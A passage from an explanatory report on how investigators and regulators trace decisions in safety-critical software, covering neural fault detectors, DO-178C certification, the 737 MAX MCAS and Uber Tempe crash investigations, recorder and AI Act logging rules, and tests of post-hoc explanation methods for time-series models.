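| LSTM | 60.6% | 80.3% | 58% | 4.0% | 192 |
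| Transformer | 51.6% | 98.3% | 93% | 9.0% | 42 |

The CNN was the fastest and most accurate of the three. The Transformer found nearly every fault only because it labeled nearly every flight faulty. The LSTM was slow because it had to process all 2,048 time steps in order. But an aircraft typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on the ground between flights, so even the LSTM was fast enough for this task.

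The sequence models' scores are too low to judge the designs fairly. A classifier that always named the most common fault would be right about 18% of the time, so the LSTM and the Transformer probably failed to train properly on the second task. Wei and colleagues raised the accuracy of a larger CNN, InceptionTime, from about 55% to 80% by tuning it for this dataset, but they do not report similar tuning for the LSTM or the Transformer. The best fault detector, at 81.9%, combined their own compact CNN with a Transformer. They did not test the compact CNN alone on that task, so the Transformer's contribution is unknown.

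Leakage between the training and test sets could also affect the ranking. Wei and colleagues used 80% of the flights for training and 20% for testing. If both sets included flights by the same aircraft before the same repair, a network could learn to recognize the aircraft. Wei and colleagues also did not test a threshold rule, although they state that statistical thresholds are inadequate for such noisy data.

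Wei and colleagues also tried to trace their CNN's diagnoses to particular sensors, using four post-hoc methods. For an oil cooler fault, three sensors appeared in the top five of every method. For two faults in the engine's air intake, no sensor appeared in all four lists, so a mechanic would not know from the rankings which sensor to check first.

### What DO-178C demands

Airborne software also has to satisfy regulators. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Its requirements are stricter for software whose failure could cause more harm. It covers the calculation itself as well as the result, unlike the EU's rules for drowsiness warnings.

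One demand is traceability, which means that developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, the number 25 in the worked TCAS II encounter implements a stated limit for altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. If a reviewer finds a comparison in the code that has no corresponding requirement, the developers must justify or remove it.

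The 45 ACAS Xu networks have roughly half a million weights in total, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Developers can trace the code that multiplies the weights, but the weights determine how the networks behave. Engineers can partly make up for this by comparing the networks with every entry in the ACAS Xu table, which specifies the right advisory for each listed situation. An LSTM that detects drowsiness has no such table. Traceability also can't establish that a requirement is safe, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

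DO-178C also requires tests that cover the structure of the code. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take a simplified TCAS rule that alerts if the time to closest approach is under 25 seconds and either the time to the same altitude is under 25 seconds or the altitude difference is under 600 feet. Four tests are enough:

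| Time to closest approach | Time to same altitude | Altitude difference | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 20 s | 800 ft | Yes |
| 30 s | 20 s | 800 ft | No |
| 20 s | 40 s | 800 ft | No |
| 20 s | 40 s | 500 ft | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the time to closest approach. The first and third differ only in the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the last two differ only in the vertical distance between the aircraft.

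A neural network can pass this kind of test too easily because its program is a few loops that multiply, add and compare with zero. A handful of inputs can run every line and produce both outcomes of every comparison, but show almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

Networks meet the limit on worst-case running time more easily than the other requirements. An ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications in every situation, and an LSTM step or a Transformer with a fixed window also takes a fixed number of operations. A threshold rule may take different branches, but engineers can count the operations on the longest one.

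Rare slow runs can still be a problem. On a desktop computer, Boniol and colleagues' decision diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average but 2,640 microseconds in the slowest of 10 million runs. On a dedicated chip with no operating system, the slowest run took 2.18 microseconds, so the desktop's long delays probably came from the computer rather than the diagram. The slowest measured run is not a proven upper limit, so certification also requires analyzing the hardware and anything else that shares it.

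### European rules for learned software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance for software that DO-178C does not fit. Developers justify the training data, the training process and the model's performance within a defined range of operating conditions, instead of tracing each weight to a requirement. They must also give users and investigators suitable explanations of the system's outputs.

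EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The non-binding proposal sets out general specifications for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that would describe the development process in detail. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The standard's first edition was to cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. An LSTM could meet that description as easily as a feed-forward network, but its developers would find it harder to prove how it behaves.

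## Finding the cause after a crash: the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's test car

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a threshold rule called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

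In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car used a type of perception software that learns from examples and is far harder to interpret than MCAS, but investigators reconstructed the car's decisions almost as closely.

### The MCAS rule

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests suggested that the engines would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the handling, partly so that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX.

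Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes the rule as it stood at the time:

1. MCAS acts only if the autopilot is off, the wing flaps are retracted and the angle of attack exceeds a limit that depends on the aircraft's speed.
2. It then tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. At low speed it can tilt it by up to 2.5 degrees.
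3. Once the angle of attack has fallen far enough, MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position.
4. If a pilot presses the trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, MCAS stops. If the angle is still too high five seconds after the pilot lets go, MCAS starts again.

The stabilizer moves about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation takes roughly nine seconds. It can tilt at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without correction would move it from neutral to its limit.

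The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer runs MCAS on a given flight, and it uses only the sensor on its own side. The left computer runs MCAS on the first flight after the aircraft is powered up, and the two then alternate. The Lion Air flight was the first of the day, so MCAS was using the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high throughout the flight. At one point it read 18 degrees while the right sensor read −3. MCAS was acting on these faulty readings whenever the flaps were retracted.

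Boeing already had a rule that could detect this fault. An alert called AOA DISAGREE was supposed to appear when the two sensors' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but MCAS did not use that comparison.

### Tracing each activation

The flight data recorder stored both sensor readings, the flap position, the automatic and manual trim commands, and the stabilizer's position. These data are enough to test each step of the rule. For example, they include automatic nose-down commands while the flaps were extended. MCAS could not have given those commands, so they probably came from an older function that adjusts the same stabilizer to control speed.

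The data also show the five-second wait. The table shows the first four activations after the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time.

| MCAS starts | Captain stops trimming nose up | MCAS starts again | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:27 | 23:25:35 | 23:25:40 | 5 s |
| 23:25:40 | 23:25:55 | 23:26:00 | 5 s |
| 23:26:00 | 23:26:12 | 23:26:17 | 5 s |
| 23:26:17 | 23:26:24 | 23:26:29 | 5 s |

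The captain kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet for more than five minutes by trimming the nose up each time MCAS activated. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this took. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose up for about 10. The force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short two-handed effort.

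The rule explains why MCAS acted but not why the sensor was wrong. An engineer had installed the left sensor the day before. The KNKT concluded that a repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated it, using a test instrument with a switch that changes its zero point. When investigators calibrated a sensor with the switch in the wrong position, it had a 25-degree error but still passed the repair manual's tests.

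A check after installation should have caught the error. KNKT investigators could explain MCAS's behavior second by second, but they could not determine whether this check had succeeded, because the engineer did not write down the readings and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

### A readable rule that pilots did not know

Boeing's engineers could read the MCAS rule, but the pilots did not know it existed. In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training on differences between the MAX and earlier models. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed.

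The AOA DISAGREE alert was also missing from the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, as about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. The Lion Air pilots received a stall warning and messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which showed what was moving the stabilizer.

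The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and survived without knowing the rule. A third pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times, to switch off the electric trim and control the stabilizer by hand. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that a crew would respond to a failure within three seconds.

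After landing, the captain reported the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore cleaned the air pressure system and released the aircraft for flight with the faulty sensor still in place.

An investigator can spend months comparing a readable rule with recorded data, but a pilot has only seconds to recognize its effects, so pilots need training and an alert that identifies the faulty input. Boeing's engineers could read the rule but underestimated what it could do. They classified an unintended activation as a "major" failure, a category that did not require their most detailed analyses. Their simulator tests covered the original limit on stabilizer movement, 0.6 degrees, but not the later limit of 2.5 degrees or repeated activations.

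The KNKT also questioned the reliance on one sensor. A failure classed as "hazardous", the next category up, must have a probability below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, or about 1 million sensor hours, so one failure meant a rate of about 1 in a million. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, but older data raise a similar concern. Boeing had counted 25 false stall warnings on 737s, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in 240 million flight hours. That rate is about 1 in 10 million, which leaves no margin below the limit.

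### The same rule fails again

Ethiopia's transport minister said that the left sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed immediately after takeoff and sent faulty data to the flight control system, according to the Ethiopian News Agency (ENA, 2022). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that false readings had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, but disputed the Ethiopian account of the sensor failure. The NTSB found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. As in the Lion Air case, the rule led investigators to a sensor, but they needed other evidence to explain why it failed.

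The NTSB also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. Informing airlines did not prevent a second accident. Flightradar24 later noted that the Ethiopian report did not address crew actions, so it is hard to judge how well the crew understood the information.

Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its rule. According to Flightradar24, the new version compares both sensors and acts only if they agree. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The Lion Air sensors were 21 degrees apart, so the new version would not have activated. The repair added little more than a few conditions, which engineers could choose because they knew exactly which step had failed.

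### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's test car was a modified Volvo with laser sensors (lidar), radar and cameras. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car's software first labeled an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that suited the label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software planned a change in speed or direction.

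Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometers per hour). The following timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

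| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
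| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

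The sensors on Uber's test car followed the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but each time the software gave her a new label, it had only one position from which to predict her path. It needed two positions a known time apart to work out her speed and direction.

The software might not have predicted that she would cross even if it had kept her earlier positions. At 3.9 seconds, her label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane because it had labeled her a vehicle. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it continually labeled a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

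### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

The delay served the same purpose as the fan rule's persistence timer, but it was much more dangerous because a car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 meters in a second. Even after the delay, the software would not brake hard unless it could avoid the collision completely. It limited deceleration to 7 meters per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 meters per second squared each second.

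The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate what earlier braking would have achieved:

- **Braking at 1.2 seconds, with the original limits:** the car was about 22 meters away. Deceleration would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour.
- **Braking at 1.2 seconds, with a faster build-up:** Uber later quadrupled the allowed rate. With that setting, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour.
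- **Braking at 4 seconds, with the original limits:** the car was about 80 meters away and could have stopped in about 42.

The one-second delay and the slow build-up both made the collision worse, but the biggest failure came earlier, when the software had several seconds of measurements and could not make a correct prediction from them.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

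The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than any of this. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors. The software log lets investigators explain what the car did, but they need the video from inside the car to explain why nobody corrected it.

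### Why the log was enough

Uber's test car logged each label, predicted path and planned action separately, so NTSB investigators could see where a wrong result entered the calculation and how later stages used it. They could do this without understanding why the perception software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. They could also see that the rule for discarding positions and the one-second delay were written in code, which Uber could change without retraining any model.

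Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to stop suppressing emergency braking. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, which recognized the pedestrian about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version included other changes. Because it also labeled the pedestrian correctly, the test does not show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own.

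How well investigators can trace a decision therefore depends on both the model and what the developer logs between stages. Even a readable rule is much less useful to them if nobody has recorded its inputs. The MCAS investigation also relied on logs of this kind. If the Lion Air recorder had stored only the stabilizer's position, the KNKT would have known that the nose went down but would have struggled to tell MCAS's commands from the pilots'.

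Logging between stages also takes little storage. If a car tracks 100 objects and stores 50 bytes about each one ten times a second, twenty seconds of logs take 1 megabyte. Twenty seconds of uncompressed video from eight two-megapixel cameras, at 30 frames per second and three bytes per pixel, takes about 29 gigabytes. Compression shrinks the video greatly, but it usually alters the pixels, so a replay may not reproduce the network's original output exactly.

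### If one network had done the driving

An end-to-end driving system uses one network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands or a planned path. It may have no separate label for a pedestrian and no written rule that discards the pedestrian's earlier positions. This could prevent the particular fault in Uber's software, since the network might learn to use a pedestrian's movement without first classifying her.

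If such a car had hit the pedestrian in Tempe, investigators could still have determined how fast it was going, that it didn't brake and that the operator was distracted. With the original images and the exact version of the network, they could also have replayed the drive. If the network carried a state from one moment to the next, as an LSTM does, they would also have needed that state or enough earlier video to rebuild it.

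They could then have edited the images to remove the bicycle or brighten the road, and checked whether the car braked. Such experiments can reveal which conditions lead to a failure, but they would not produce a timeline like the NTSB's, because the network would have no logged label or prediction to show whether it had failed to detect her, misjudged her path or responded too late. Developers can add outputs that list detected objects, but the steering may not depend on them, and post-hoc explanations of the network must themselves be tested.

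This problem now affects cars on public roads. In early 2024, Tesla announced that a single network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving in its Full Self-Driving software, which a driver must supervise. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

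In a system with logged stages, an investigator could check whether a car that ran a red light had misread the light's color, matched the light to the wrong lane or ignored it when planning. In an end-to-end system, a display that correctly shows a red light would not be enough to identify the cause, because the part of the network that controls the car might not have used that information.

### What the law requires recorders to keep

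Ordinary crash recorders would not fill this gap. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule for cars that have a recorder. It lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises its frequency from two to ten readings per second. The required data include speed, braking and accelerator use. In Tempe, a recorder like this would have shown that the car barely slowed, but not that its software kept changing the pedestrian's label.

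UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate record of events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency maneuver. The record helps establish whether the driver or the software was in control, but the regulation does not require a record of what the software detected or predicted.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logging more broadly. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The original text applied this duty from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates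 until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The duty does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For most systems it does cover, the Act does not list which intermediate results a developer must log. A hospital alarm built in stages and one built as a single network could therefore both comply but leave an investigator with very different amounts of evidence.

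## Experiments on explaining the decisions of sequence models

Engineers can trace a threshold rule's alarm to its inputs using only the rule's log. If a single neural network turns measurements directly into an alarm, they need post-hoc explanation, which Rudin argues against relying on for high-stakes decisions.

Researchers have tested methods for explaining sequence models' decisions on time series, often by planting a known pattern in artificial data and checking whether the explanation identifies it. The explanations often identify the right moment or sensor, but different methods can explain the same alarm differently.

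### Three methods on one small series

Suppose a small network monitors the fan's horizontal vibration and has just received three readings: 4, 2 and 3 millimeters per second. The healthy level is 2, so the readings are above it by a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1. The network raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5. From readings to score, it happens to compute

F = 0.2 × a² × c

which gives 0.8. Nobody would know this formula for a real network, but here it makes it possible to check the explanations. The alarm depends on both the early and the late vibration, because the score would be zero without either one.

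Attention weights are the easiest explanation to obtain, because a network with an attention layer computes them anyway. However, a large weight on one moment does not necessarily mean that the reading at that moment caused the alarm, because the layer applies its weights to values from earlier layers, not to the readings themselves. Suppose the weights on three moments are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The weighted average is 0.80. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same average, but a reader who took them as an explanation would attribute the alarm to the first two readings instead of the last.

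Gradient methods measure how much the score changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this effect along a path from a harmless baseline x′, here a healthy fan, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0.5, every reading is halfway between its healthy value and its actual one. Along this path, the gradient for the early reading is 0.8α², which averages 0.267. Multiplying this average by the reading's excess of 2 gives it an importance of 0.53. The late reading gets 0.27 and the middle one gets 0, so the three add up to the score of 0.8.

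Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every subset S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others are at the healthy level. The middle reading is already at the healthy level, so only the early and late readings can change the score. The score is 0.8 when both have their actual values and 0 otherwise. Each therefore gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0) = 0.4.

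Both calculations are correct, but the two methods define importance differently. Integrated gradients gives the early reading twice the importance of the late one, while the Shapley values are equal. A late excess below 0.625 would have prevented the alarm, but neither result shows this.

Integrated gradients can point to the wrong reading when an alarm is missed. If the late excess had been only 0.1, the score would have been 0.08 and the fan would have kept running. The method would still rank the early reading first, although the alarm failed because the late vibration was too weak. An engineer can fix this by using a failure the network detected as the baseline. With the original readings as that baseline, the method assigns the whole shortfall of 0.72 to the late reading.

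### What an explanation costs to run

The fan's LSTM from the first section needs 5.2 million multiplications to process a three-second window from the start. A run that also computes gradients requires about three times as much computation. The table shows what explaining one alarm would require on a processor that performs 50 million multiplications a second.

| Explanation | Runs of the network | Time |
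|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, if the network has them | No extra runs | None |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over 50 points | 50, with gradients | 16 seconds |
| Shapley values for the 4 measurements | 16 | 1.7 seconds |
| Shapley values for all 1,200 readings | 2¹²⁰⁰ | Impossible |

The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so programs either group the inputs or sample a small share of the subsets. The times in the table are also based on a single healthy baseline. Averaging over hundreds of recordings instead would make the Shapley calculations take hundreds of times longer.

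An explanation has a deadline only if someone needs it to decide what to do next, such as an operator choosing which valve to close. The fan can stop before the explanation is ready, and an investigator can wait hours for one. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) sets a limit of one second for explanations at a water-treatment plant whose sensors report once a second. Its LSTM checks ten-second windows of data from 44 sensors and actuators for cyberattacks.

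Calculating exact Shapley values for 44 devices would require evaluating about 17.6 trillion subsets. ShaTS kept each device's readings together and sampled 880 subsets. KernelSHAP, a widely used program, treated all 690 inputs separately and sampled 3,428 subsets. Both programs filled in the missing inputs from 500 background recordings. If every subset needs one model run per recording, explaining one window takes 440,000 runs with ShaTS and about 1.7 million with KernelSHAP.

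On a workstation with a fast graphics processor, ShaTS met the one-second limit in most settings tested, and KernelSHAP missed it more often. But these timing tests used at most 320 background recordings, so they do not show whether ShaTS meets the limit with all 500.

Gradient methods can be much faster. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports that its variant of integrated gradients takes 40 milliseconds per patient on hospital data. That is fast enough for a nurse to use, but it would take up all of the 40 milliseconds between readings in the phone handover study.

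### Planted patterns and swapped attention weights

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether ten explanation methods could find a block of readings that the researchers had marked themselves. Each series contained noise or another artificial signal, with 50 measurements at each of 50 moments. They usually marked the block by adding 1 to its readings in one class and subtracting 1 in the other. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers on 70 such datasets and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy.

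The methods generally found the right moments but marked almost every measurement at those moments as important. On the fan, an engineer would learn when the trouble started but not whether the vibration or the temperature set off the alarm. The LSTM was especially hard to explain. Replacing the inputs the methods marked as important reduced its accuracy about as much as replacing randomly chosen ones.

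Ismail and colleagues improved the results by first finding the important moments and then testing each measurement at those moments. For a convolutional network and a block in the middle of the series, this raised a combined measure of precision and sensitivity from 0.331 to 0.399, where 1 is perfect. It also takes much more computation. Testing every moment, and then every measurement at every moment, would require 2,550 additional importance maps per series, although a cutoff reduces this number by skipping unimportant moments.

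Jain and Wallace (2019) had already criticized the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied LSTMs that process text, including one that judges whether a movie review is positive. For one negative review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste". They found different weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, almost certainly negative. Across movie reviews, the ranking of words by attention had a correlation of only 0.37 with the ranking by gradients, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately.

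This is probably because an LSTM's state at one word contains information about the words around it. Similarly, in sensor data, a high weight on the last moment may reflect something that happened much earlier.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, detaching them from the network that computes them. They argued that a fair test must train a complete network that produces the misleading weights, and that attention can provide one valid explanation without being the only one.

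To test whether the attention weights contain useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the LSTM's attention weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to be misleading. But on notes about anemia, the misleading weights (0.932) worked as well as the LSTM's (0.931).

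Wiegreffe and Pinter made a good case that attention weights are not arbitrary. But the weights give only one of several possible explanations of a decision, which is not enough for an accident investigator who needs to know which inputs produced it.

### Newer tests on time series

A common test of an explanation removes the inputs it ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Jang and colleagues found that this test can miss important inputs when their effects cancel out. For example, if removing one input lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5 and then removing another raises it back to 0.8, removing both at once shows no change, although both matter. Jang and colleagues instead remove inputs one at a time and add up the size of each change, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in this example.

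Removing readings one by one instead of all at once reversed the ranking of two explanation methods for a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care. When the top 20% of readings were removed all at once, ContraLSP, a method designed for time series, looked better than integrated gradients because fewer of the network's predictions stayed the same (92.1% compared with 97.4%). When the top 50 readings were removed one by one, the total change in predictions was 0.342 for integrated gradients and only 0.013 for ContraLSP. TIMING, which keeps some stretches of the series unchanged while it computes the gradients, reached 0.366.

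On artificial data, though, ContraLSP recovered much more of the planted pattern than either gradient method. A network may need only part of that pattern, so an explanation that marks all of it can describe the data correctly but misrepresent what the network uses. Tests that remove readings have a different problem, because they can create series unlike any in the network's training data.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tried to avoid both problems. They started with computer-generated pictures of birds and turned each bird's outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from its center. Erasing a wing from the picture changes the matching part of the series, and the drop in the classifier's output shows how much it relied on the wing. The training data for the original bird pictures include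 birds with missing parts, so pictures with a part erased still resemble the training data.

Nine explanation methods showed significant limitations in tests on images, tables and time series. However, the time-series classifier was a large set of random filters followed by a linear model, not an LSTM or a Transformer, and it was fairly inaccurate, with an F1 of 0.63.

An explanation method can miss much of a pattern even when the test favors it. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) introduces a method that computes Shapley values for groups of related measurements over stretches of time. It had the highest average overlap with planted patterns of the methods compared, but this was only 0.403, where 1 is a perfect match. If an explanation marks as many readings as the pattern contains, an overlap of 0.403 means that about 57% of the marked readings are right. According to the paper, the test may favor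 this method because the planted patterns have the same structure as its groups.

### Looking inside the network

Some newer methods examine a network's internal calculations as well as its inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. The paper's Transformer correctly identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing a Japanese vowel 97.6% of the time.

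They chose a recording that the Transformer had misclassified, giving the correct speaker a probability of only 10.7%. Then they replaced the output of one attention head, a unit that performs its own attention calculation, with its output from a correctly classified recording of the same speaker. The correct speaker's probability rose to about 79%. This is stronger evidence than an attention weight because it shows that changing this part of the network changes the decision.

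Locating the important moments was harder. Replacing the head's output one moment at a time produced changes that added up to 0.43, while replacing all 25 moments together produced a change of 0.68. The moments interact, so a list of separate contributions can't fully describe what the head does. Testing every moment in every head takes 600 runs, even for this small network. An investigator would also need a similar recording that the network classified correctly, which may not exist after an unusual accident. Kalnāre and colleagues used only one dataset and two pairs of recordings.

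A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal values as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds dictionaries of 1,280 patterns for five networks that make predictions from a patient's first 48 hours of intensive-care data. Each pattern is active in up to four periods and involves a short list of measurements. One kind of pattern, for example, corresponds to shock that requires drugs to raise blood pressure.

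To test the explanations, Yeo and colleagues replaced each of the highest-ranked readings with the same patient's nearest other reading of the same kind. The table shows how much this changed the predictions of three of the networks. A higher number means that the network relied more on the readings the explanation ranked highest.

| Explanation method | Basic Transformer | HyMaTE | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|
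| Sparse autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.016 |
| Ismail and colleagues' two-step method | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values) | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Random ranking | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The sparse autoencoder did best on four of the five networks but poorly on STraTS, which mixes information from different measurements too thoroughly for the method to separate them. The best explanation method for one network therefore may not work on another. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the patterns in the new dictionary shared 77% of their measurements with those in the old one, so the explanation also depends somewhat on the training run.

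A language model wrote the pattern labels. Four clinicians rated 30 of them for plausibility and gave them average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. In a comparison of written explanations, those based on the patterns no longer clearly beat ordinary importance rankings without the labels. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can produce a fluent medical explanation from almost any source, whether or not it reflects how the network reached its prediction.

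### Can a rough ranking find a faulty sensor?

An engineer may not need a complete explanation. In a plant with 44 devices, a ranking that puts the faulty one near the top can save hours of checking, even if the importance values are wrong.

The water-treatment study gives the most direct evidence for this. Its LSTM detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS ranked the attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 of those 21 cases, and KernelSHAP did so in 6. A random guess would be right once in 44 attempts. ShaTS identified the right one of the plant's six stages in 19 cases, compared with 8 for KernelSHAP. In one attack, ShaTS ranked the wrong valve first, but it was in the same stage as the right one, so an operator would still have started in the right part of the plant.

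These results probably overstate how well ShaTS would work on a new attack. Franco de la Peña and colleagues divided every 1,000 seconds of data between training and testing, so parts of a long attack could appear in both. They compared ShaTS only with KernelSHAP, not with a simple rule that picks the sensor furthest from its usual range. They measured whether the ranking was right but did not test whether it helped an engineer find the fault sooner.

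Rankings are less reliable when measurements depend on each other. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that many methods change inputs as if they were independent. On the fan, such a method might combine violent vibration with the temperature of a healthy bearing. This combination may never happen in a real failure, so the network's response to it would be a poor basis for ranking the measurements.

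Averaging importance scores over time can also hide the order of events. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) applied integrated gradients and Shapley values to an LSTM and averaged each measurement's importance over the first 100 samples after a disturbance. The averages make the two methods easier to compare, but an engineer looking for the original fault also needs to know which measurement changed first.

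### Readable models that track time

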